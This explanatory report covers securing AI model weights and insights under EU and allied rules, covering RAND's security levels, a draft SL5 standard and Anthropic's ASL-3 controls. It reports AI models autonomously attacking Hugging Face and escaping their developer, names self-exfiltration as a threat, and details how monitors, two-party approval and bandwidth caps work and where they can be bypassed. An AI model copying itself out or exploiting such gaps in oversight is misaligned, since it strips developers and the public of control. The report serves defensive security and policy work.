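# Protecting AI models and AI infrastructure from theft and sabotage under EU and allied rules

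## Assets, attackers and laws

AI model security is the practice of protecting AI models, the knowledge used to build them and the machines that run them against theft, tampering and sabotage. Much of it is ordinary corporate security, such as vetting staff, patching software and locking server rooms. The unusual part is the trained model, a set of files that is expensive to make but cheap to copy, and that can harm people who have never dealt with its developer. Several bodies of European Union law are relevant, though legislators wrote most of them for other purposes.

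### What there is to steal or damage

The most valuable files are the weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Models have billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone who copies them can run the model without going through its developer.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on the weights because they combine the results of everything else the developer paid for: computing power, data and improvements in method. A rival would need all of these to rebuild the model, but a thief with the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the structure of the weights may reveal. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND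 estimated that running a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. At that rate, a thief could have had GPT-4 write more than ten trillion words for what it cost to train. Both models are long out of date, but the gap between training and running costs remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

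RAND estimates that the weights of such a model take up terabytes, so they fit on a few ordinary disks. Their size helps defenders somewhat, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to spot than a few pages of text. Once a copy is out, though, nobody can recall it. Hosting sites can delete the copies they know about, which deters casual users, but anyone who has stored the files keeps them.

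RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts may still have occurred, since a company may not notice that its weights were copied, or may notice and not disclose it.

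Developers also hold algorithmic insights, which are knowledge of how to build or train better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the study of weights, illustrates their value by noting that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. Insights sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the best are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party, so defenders cannot rely on watching for terabyte-sized transfers.

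Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, without any research, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers. Had an adversary obtained that technique before its inventors published it, the advantage would have carried over from one generation of models to the next. To use an insight, however, the thief must already have chips, data and engineers, and a thief without them can only sell it on.

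Training data are less of a secret, because developers scrape much of the material from public sources or buy it from brokers, as RAND notes, and so never controlled it exclusively. Tampering is the greater concern, since anyone who can add to the data may be able to change how the finished model behaves. The training pipeline consists of the code and tools that turn data into a model. Its code can be worth stealing, and anyone who can edit it can tamper with the resulting model.

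The last assets are the chips and buildings. They are hardly secret, and they are valuable because they work. An attacker may want to disable them or use them to reach the model weights they hold.

### Open-weight and closed models

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Most of these developers keep their training code and data private, so the models are not fully open-source. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and customers send it questions through an app or a programming interface. Most of this subject does not apply to open-weight models because, as RAND observes, guarding one copy of something public has no value.

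Theft turns a closed model into something close to an open-weight one. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it and block those who abuse it. CBS News reported that Anthropic did this in 2026 when it found accounts using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A developer cannot do this when a stolen copy runs on someone else's computer. Many safeguards are in the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, and anyone who holds the weights can train those safeguards away. A thief also has no reputation to protect or product to keep on the market.

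Open weights let researchers with little money study and adapt models, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

How much a thief gains from stealing closed weights depends on how good the free alternatives are. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could wipe out potentially years of technological advantage, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that leading closed models are less than one year ahead of leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. Benchmarks may understate the gap. Still, "years" seems high for the theft of any single model, though it is more plausible if the thief also takes the insights behind it.

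### Four harms and who would seek them

An attacker can copy a model's weights, or copy its abilities without the weights by querying it in bulk and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. An attacker can also corrupt a model so that it still runs but behaves as the attacker wishes, perhaps only when a hidden trigger appears, or put the infrastructure out of action. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* likewise treats theft, malicious modification and sabotage as separate threats. This separation makes sense because measures that keep weights from being copied do not protect against a power cut or prevent distillation through ordinary access to the model.

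Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises RAND's ranking of attackers by resources, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. An attacker's motive matters as much as their resources when judging a law.

The easiest way for criminals to make money from a model is to use it at someone else's expense. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an automated tool that finds models left open on the internet and uses them to plan break-ins while the owners pay for the computing. The security firm Symantec caught it with a decoy server, which logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them from people or programs looking for a way in. This is theft of use, which strictly fits none of the four harms because the intruder copies nothing and breaks nothing in the model. A criminal group that could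 reach the weights of a leading model would presumably take those too, to sell them or run them without safeguards.

Rival firms have more use for abilities and insights. A company that sells its own model would struggle to explain an exact copy of someone else's, but it can pass off a model trained on a competitor's answers as its own work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). If the numbers are right, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, too few to make the activity obvious from any single account's traffic.

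Insiders already have access, so defences against outsiders do little to stop them. They are best placed to take insights, which they may carry in memory, and they may act for themselves, for a new employer or for a government. Some mean no harm but talk too much. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated approaches through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest.

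States could want any of the four. They are also the most likely to corrupt or disable a model, because doing so brings in no money but could be useful in a conflict. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) announced letters to the heads of nine AI companies, warning that the Chinese Communist Party uses state-backed programmes, infiltration of companies and coercion to get at AI technology, and asking whether the companies could stop it. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which protects against criminal syndicates and insiders but not against capable states. The report relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it.

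The newest attackers are AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). An agent's targets are harder to predict than a burglar's. Regulators already name self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control, as one possibility.

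### The legal layers

Five bodies of law bear on these harms.

| Layer | Whom it binds | Before or after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | Anyone who wrongfully takes, uses or discloses a secret, and later recipients who ought to have known | After, in the civil courts |
| General cybersecurity law (the EU's NIS2 directive) | Organisations in the sectors it lists | Mostly before |
| AI-specific law (Article 55 of the EU's AI Act) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Before |
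| Export control | Whoever sends controlled technology abroad | Before, and only against permitted transfers |
| Criminal law | People and companies that attack systems on purpose | After, by prosecution |

The European Union's trade secret law, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), protects information only if its holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a careless developer may have no claim after a theft. Developers who meet this condition can seek damages, an injunction and the recall of infringing goods, according to EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*. These remedies cannot recover model weights from someone beyond the reach of European courts.

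According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act places a security duty on the developer whether or not a theft has occurred, and the accompanying code of practice also covers insider threats and self-exfiltration.

Export controls instead target the developer's own customers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which essentially forced them offline. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the department invoked its powers over technology that might reach a foreign military or spy agency. Such an order can keep a model from a buyer, but it does not prevent theft.

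Criminal law comes closest to what most people mean by theft, but it has gaps. The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires member states, except Denmark, to punish intentional access to a computer system without right, at least where the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Its separate offence of illegal system interference fits digital sabotage, because it covers anyone who seriously hinders a system by feeding in, damaging or deleting data. But the directive's definition of a legal person excludes states and public bodies exercising state authority. Under its preamble, a breach of terms of service should not by itself bring criminal liability, which probably protects a good deal of distillation from prosecution. The access offence also requires intent, so it fits badly when an AI agent breaks into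 a company during a test, since the engineers who ran the test may not have intended the break-in.

### Why a developer may protect too little

A developer loses money when someone steals its model, so it has good reason to spend on security until a further euro would save it less than a euro of its own losses. This calculation leaves out other people's losses. If a gang uses a stolen model to shut down a hospital, the harm to patients does not appear in the developer's accounts. Nevo gives a starker example, in which a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime that costs the company nothing in peacetime.

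Competition makes this worse, since a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind them. As evidence, Nevo cites what companies had publicly promised when the essay appeared. Google DeepMind planned to reach only the second of RAND's five security levels for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures even for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies may do more than they promise publicly and have reason to keep the details quiet.

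Better incentives would not close all of the shortfall, because even a company with perfect incentives would need help with two problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot see the classified intelligence that governments hold about attackers, and securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

The gap may not always run in the same direction. When an insight that broadly improves AI leaks, its owner usually loses, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that whether society loses is highly contested. Wider access to cheaper and better models could be good or dangerous, depending on what the models can do. The case for making a developer spend more on security than it would choose to is fairly strong for weights that could help someone build a weapon. It is much weaker for a trick that makes training ten per cent cheaper,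 because the developer may well want more secrecy than the public interest justifies.

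## RAND's five security levels

To decide how much security is enough, a developer first has to decide which attackers it wants to stop. Stopping an intelligence service takes stronger defences than stopping a hobbyist, and those defences take years to build and get in the way of everyone's work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gave companies and governments a vocabulary for that choice. It defines five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC is short for operational capacity), and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the attackers with the same number. Under the EU's code of practice, developers now make a similar choice when they state which attackers their defences should stop.

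### How the scale came about

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government security staff, specialists from the wider security industry, independent AI experts who had once worked at leading AI companies, and two people who study insider threats. RAND also searched academic papers, official documents and press reports for real attacks.

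From this material, the researchers defined the attacker classes and listed the routes by which someone could reach and copy a model's weights. They kept a route if they found a real case or a close parallel, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. The researchers assigned defences to levels using a starting rule that a defence against a route belongs at the lowest level whose matching attacker has more than a minimal chance of using that route.

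The resulting numbers are informed opinion, not measured break-in rates. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores, so RAND published a rough consensus rather than a calculated average. RAND overruled experts when the evidence contradicted them, for example when someone called a route infeasible for a class of attacker that had already used it. The study covers only theft, not poisoned training data or attacks that disable a model.

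### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by the size of a single operation, and each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
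| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
| OC4 | State agencies on standard operations | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, means to intercept communications |
| OC5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

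The budgets understate what states can do. An OC4 operation has $100,000 per person for a year, which might not cover much more than salaries. But the agency running it has already paid for its wiretaps and its stock of undisclosed software flaws, and RAND points out that reusing them costs little. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A company with a valuable model should therefore probably expect to be the target of OC4 operations. Whether it also faces OC5 operations depends on whether some government counts the model among its few most important targets.

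RAND's OC3 class includes both a ten-person criminal gang and a single disgruntled researcher because stopping either takes a similar investment, though the defences only partly overlap.

### Thirty-eight routes and one bribe

The study lists 38 attack vectors, as security specialists call such routes, in nine categories. Four categories, with 15 vectors between them, are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system. The remaining categories are:

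- weaknesses specific to AI systems
- access to protected data or networks, for example by picking up the faint signals that equipment gives off
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, meaning approaches through people

RAND's list of attacks runs from exploiting unpatched software to a military takeover of the building. Some attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others exploit carelessness. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. In most cases an attacker needs only one open route, so a company cannot make up for weak physical security with excellent encryption.

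RAND scores bribing an employee, for example, at 1 for OC1 and OC2 (a chance of success of up to 20 per cent), 4 for OC3 and OC4 (60 to 80 per cent), and 5 for OC5 (more than 80 per cent). The score jumps at OC3, where the budget rises from $10,000 to $1 million. The budget is ten times larger at OC4, but the score stays the same, perhaps because $1 million is already enough to bribe most people who would accept a bribe.

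The percentages are for an attempt by the most capable attacker in the class against an average technology company with only basic defences. An attempt succeeds if the bribe brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps must follow. The 4 for OC3 therefore means that one attempt would probably get a crime syndicate some useful help at such a company, not that the syndicate would probably steal a leading model by bribery.

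Getting a spy hired is harder. RAND scores it 1 for attackers up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. In the scoring table, nine vectors (the study's text counts eight) score 1 for all attackers up to OC3 and higher only for states. They include armed break-ins and pressure on the organisation itself. A security team used to dealing with criminals may have no defence against these attacks.

### From SL1 to SL5

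SL1 should stop amateurs. A company reaches this level mostly by using modern cloud services and commercial security products properly, with multifactor login, regular updates, limited permissions and a log of who opened sensitive files. RAND advises companies at this level not to build their own security tools, because doing so would be more likely to add new flaws than to fix known ones. SL1 would do almost nothing to stop a bribed employee with permission to read the weights from stealing them.

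SL2 should stop professional hackers who make only a moderate effort or pick their targets at random. The company stores the weights on servers, not laptops, and tracks copies on its network. Staff log in with hardware keys, and outsiders review the company's defences. Most of this is good industry practice applied without gaps. Bribing an employee would probably still work, since RAND excludes insiders from the threats SL2 should stop and calls them one of the biggest risks at this level.

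SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders, and it makes bribery harder. Staff can reach the weights only through a software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, so an attacker may have to bribe two people. The company also gives fewer employees access, sets decoys for intruders and runs a programme to detect insider threats. It hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, including by simulating an insider. RAND asks for two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. It also extends the scrutiny of suppliers to those that provide air conditioning.

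SL4 should stop most standard operations by state agencies. At this level, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points and wants the main restrictions built into the hardware itself. Confidential computing, for example, protects data while the processor is working on them, even from someone who controls the rest of the computer. The AI company also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity and employs people who can find previously unknown software flaws (zero-days). The number of independent security layers rises to four.

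SL4 also includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. The limit works because the weights are much larger than the model's answers. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the only link out carries 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights would take about 230 days of uninterrupted use. The same link could carry some 16,000 words of answers every second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a chatbot with millions of users.

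SL5 is meant to defend against the few operations that the most capable states care about most. RAND makes a weaker claim for it than for the lower levels. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks in its class, but that an SL5 system can only "plausibly" be claimed to do so. The weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. Everyone who enters works under supervision, and strict transfer rules keep even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room, which would make theft by a bribed employee difficult. The company develops its own software and hardware or buys them from an extremely reliable source, and it maintains eight independent layers of security. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

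In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" because some of the necessary products did not exist. The hardest case was a model that communicates with the internet, which no company could protect against the most capable states. RAND gave five years as an example of how long the missing measures might take to develop and deploy, which would mean about 2029. It also doubted that companies would do this work unless pressed to.

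### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was already sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Such wide disagreement suggests that nobody outside a few intelligence services really knows what the top of the scale requires, and people inside those services cannot say much about it.

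The experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND describes a heated debate over limits on the output rate. Some experts called them extremely useful, with little harm to legitimate users, and others called them both ineffective and harmful. Given the arithmetic above, the two camps may have had different uses in mind, because a limit that works for a laboratory can make a public service unusable.

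The study may also underestimate state attackers. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any estimate based on publicly known cases will be too low. The researchers could not check the experts' impressions.

### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of what SL5 would require in practice. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with government specialists, data centre operators and security engineers from AI companies. The draft concentrates on measures a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The group wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding they need it.

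Thiergart and colleagues cover more than RAND did. They want to protect research software and the data that go into and come out of a model, as well as the weights, and to prevent tampering and shutdowns as well as theft. They have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that such a company would increasingly get its value from using its best model internally rather than selling access to it, so it could take the model off the internet.

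The SL5 network has no public-facing parts, so it avoids the problem of the connected model without solving it. If the company also wanted to sell access to the same model, it would have to keep a copy somewhere less secure, and that copy would be the easier one to steal.

Within the isolated network, the most sensitive models sit in smaller sealed areas called weight enclaves. Only tested, cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write code interactively inside. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits the rate of outgoing data so that stealing the weights would take impractically long, even if nobody noticed the attempt. Larger transfers must leave on encrypted disks. To save capacity, a model in the enclave could send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models in the wider network would then carry out.

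The buildings follow the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray radio signals, and no wireless devices. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times, so bribing one person gains an attacker very little.

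The chips must stop their host computer from reading their memory, encrypt the traffic between them and reject unauthorised code. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they depend on the host's processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. Chip designers must add such features before production starts, so a company has to ask for them years in advance.

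Thiergart and colleagues name several open questions that could change the design. They do not know whether private background checks can be adequate. They require companies to hold incoming data in a separate area and screen it for hidden attacks, but concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state attacker. If not, companies might have to give up training one model at several sites, or carry results between sites on disks, perhaps once a day.

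The draft counts AI models that try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat, but it has no measures specifically for them yet. According to the draft, defences against states should also address much of this threat. That seems right for the bandwidth cap, which works the same way whoever is trying to get the weights out, but it is less obvious for background checks.

### Guarding what people know

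A bandwidth cap does not stop the theft of a secret that fits into a few sentences. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They proposed five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which a company adds to its protection for weights.

The revised list contains 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Six are new, including leaks by former employees, looking over a researcher's shoulder and drawing out information in conversation. The four ordinary hacking categories now contain ten vectors, down from 15, while the category for access to protected data and networks, which includes surveillance, has nine, up from three.

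Insights are harder to guard than weights, largely because researchers need them wherever they work. At SL2, a company can require that weights never leave its servers, so attackers have no reason to target laptops or home offices for a copy. It cannot restrict insights in the same way. Nor can it protect only a few major insights and guard the rest less carefully. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

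Bribing an employee also becomes simpler, because the employee has no huge files to get past the monitoring. The most useful precaution is compartmentalisation, which means limiting what any one employee knows. At ISL2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 formalises this with compartments that have code names and access lists, and ISL4 separates the compartments by encryption. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

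At ISL4, companies plant false information to trace leaks. They also require employees to take holidays so that colleagues have a chance to notice anything strange in the absent employees' work. ISL5 prohibits remote work on the protected insights and includes on-site living quarters.

These measures are expensive, and compartmentalizing work also makes it difficult for AI researchers to combine insights from different areas, as they often need to. An internal AI assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another. Most of the experts from the intelligence world considered measures such as shielded rooms essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether they were worth the cost.

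A company can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. That combination seems sensible for many developers, because it is doubtful that keeping ordinary efficiency tricks secret benefits the public. It would be a poor choice for a company whose methods could help others build dangerous models cheaply.

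### Attackers who use AI models

RAND's attacker classes are based on people, time and money, but AI models may let attackers do more with the same resources. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported that AI models had completed a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

Twenty hours is about two and a half working days, which fits the "several days" of an OC1 operation. But OC1 attackers lack skill, and many of them presumably could not complete such an attack. A model that supplies the skill could lift a hobbyist towards OC2 without the hobbyist learning anything or hiring anyone. That is still far from OC3, where ten professionals working for three months put in roughly 5,000 hours, or 250 times the twenty hours.

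Completing a simulated exercise does not show that a model would succeed reliably, and at a real company a failed attempt may alert the security team before the model tries again. Still, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models suggests that the danger extends beyond simulations.

The definitions allow for some of this change, because an OC3 operation is comparable to the work of ten professionals and two people with good software could qualify. The scores are more likely to go out of date. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access), password cracking and all five AI-specific ones. It did not mark the discovery of individual zero-days, which it scored 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, though help from AI may matter most there. If amateurs became as good at finding zero-days as syndicates were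 in 2024, SL1 would no longer stop the attackers it is meant to stop.

Each score describes a single operation, so the number of attempts also matters. An attacker with a 20 per cent chance of success per attempt has an almost 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. AI agents could let attackers make repeated attempts with less effort.

AI should barely change the other scores, because it does not give an amateur $1 million for bribes, get anyone past a guard or provide a state's legal cover. It therefore seems more likely to make the lower security levels less effective than to create new OC5 attackers. A company at SL3 may face the same strongest attacker as before, but many more attackers who are nearly as strong.

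### Whether SL5 needs the state

RAND thought that a company would probably need help from the national security community to implement all of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues point out that private employers can use only background information they can legally obtain, which may not be enough to catch a foreign agent with a well-prepared cover story. They add that the US government reserves its highest grade of network encryption device for itself and its contractors, and that a private company generally needs a government contract to use the government's trusted chip suppliers. Companies might get such help through classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new laws.

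These arrangements are American, so a European developer would need equivalents from its own government. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in a country whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. A government that helps to guard a model also gains closer access to it, which some developers and neighbouring countries will not welcome.

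State help does not guarantee success either. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies. If the most pessimistic experts are right, a company could pay for shielded buildings, slow down its research and lose the weights anyway. Even then, SL5 would still be useful, because a defence that only a state's top-priority operations can defeat protects every model those operations do not target.

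Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts at the insights workshop disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth the cost of strong security. Neither side generally denied that such security was expensive or that it was needed. For most models, it is surely not worth the cost. The case is much stronger for a model that can do AI research by itself, which is why the Task Force chose such a model.

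Timing may be the bigger difficulty. The Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, close to the date implied by RAND's five years. But Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only a year or two from building its next generation on its own. AI companies have reasons to sound close to such goals, so these dates may slip. Even so, a company that orders the buildings and chips only once it has such a model will have to run the model for years without them.

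## Anthropic's safeguards for its model weights

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published a fairly detailed account of how it protects them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for models that could cause catastrophes. One part of ASL-3 makes a model harder to misuse through Anthropic's own products. The other part, the ASL-3 security standard, is meant to stop people from stealing the weights.

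The policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did not know whether Opus 4 met that threshold but could no longer rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

### Which attackers the standard covers

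Under the standard, Anthropic should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, and state programmes that attack many targets at once without singling Anthropic out. The standard does not cover either states that target Anthropic specifically or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-like resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

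Anthropic's standard classifies insiders oddly, by their access rather than their skill. An insider is "basic" if they have no access to the systems that process the weights, and "sophisticated" if they have standing access or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who can request access for an afternoon therefore counts as a sophisticated insider, whom the standard does not cover.

This exclusion was new. Until 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote, which seems to understate it, since people with access are best placed to take the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so ASL-3 covers less than SL3 on this point, despite the similar name. Some of Anthropic's controls make theft harder for employees with access, but the company does not claim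 they are enough.

Anthropic has given two reasons for not designing its safeguards to stop capable states. In 2025 it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these states' ability to do harm. That is plausible for biological weapons, because a state with a weapons programme already employs specialists. It is less convincing for a model that is good at hacking. Stolen weights could also leak from that state to someone who needs the help more. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic wrote instead that defending against such attackers would take more investment in security than it had achieved so far, a reason that applies however capable the model is.

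### Approvals, approved software and other controls

Anthropic added more than 100 controls for ASL-3, including two-party control. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. A hacker who steals one employee's login cannot get the weights with it alone. Anthropic had recommended this design in a 2023 post on securing advanced models, arguing that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems.

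Two-party control depends on the second person taking the request seriously. A similar check exists in Claude Code, a tool that Anthropic's staff use to have the model write and run programs, where a human must approve many of the commands. According to the February 2026 report, Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to disguise a command, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Requests for the weights are presumably much rarer, so the second person should pay closer attention to them.

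Staff computers run only software Anthropic has approved, so a malicious attachment should not run even if someone opens it. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature from the author, and Claude helps review routine changes. Anthropic also sets decoys for intruders. In an earlier plan, it mentioned fake model weights as one kind.

The February report adds several measures against stolen logins. Employees with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even when the login is valid. Cloud rules also stop anyone from writing the weights to storage outside Anthropic's protected area.

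Claude itself is a possible insider, since it works on Anthropic's code and infrastructure. In February 2026 a second model was checking at least 10 per cent of Claude Code's edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of employees. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Other models filtered and summarised the alarms, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In early trials, the checking model caught 91 to 100 per cent of staged attacks, but Anthropic had not tested the filtering step. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work, with AI models searching them for threats, by January 2027.

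ASL-3 also called for 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security, and 5.2 per cent did in May 2025. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work. So some people or systems could get around some of the controls when the standard took effect, and Anthropic did not say which.

### Slowing a thief down

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it considers experimental. RAND recommends such a limit, called an egress bandwidth control, at SL4, a higher level than the one Anthropic was aiming for.

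A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Sending out a copy at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one hundredth of that speed, 10 megabits a second, it takes about 9.3 days.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy, 8 bits per weight | Compressed copy, 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
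| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days |

Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so actual transfer times would be longer. A three-terabyte model would take almost four weeks to transfer at 10 megabits a second.

The delay gives the security team time to notice a theft. A two-hour theft can be over before anyone reads the first alert, while a nine-day theft would have to go unnoticed for at least one working week. A partial copy of a model is also of little use, so cutting the connection on the eighth day would still prevent most of the damage. Anthropic adds that to set the limit, it had to find out how data were leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

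Slowing a theft helps only if someone is monitoring for it, and a patient thief can hide a slow transfer in normal traffic. The bandwidth limit must also apply to the combined traffic of all exits, because ten exits limited to 10 megabits a second each could together transfer a terabyte in about 22 hours.

A thief can also compress the weights. Rounding each one from 8 bits to 4 halves the file and usually makes the model somewhat worse, which the thief may well accept. The limit also doesn't stop someone who gets into the building from copying the weights directly to a disk. At one gigabyte a second, copying the whole terabyte takes about 17 minutes.

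Legitimate transfers are harder to deal with, because a developer has to move a new model from the machines that trained it to those that serve customers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ran on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own. Developers are unlikely to wait nine days for each transfer, so they presumably have faster channels, and a thief who can redirect one of these channels avoids the limit.

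In 2025 Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. It does not state the actual rate in its ASL-3 report or in its published list of controls from February 2026, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real numbers.

### Weights in use

Encryption at rest protects the weights while they are stored on a disk. Someone who steals the disk can't read the data without the key, which a sensible company keeps somewhere else. This encryption does not stop a thief who copies the weights from a machine that has already decrypted them.

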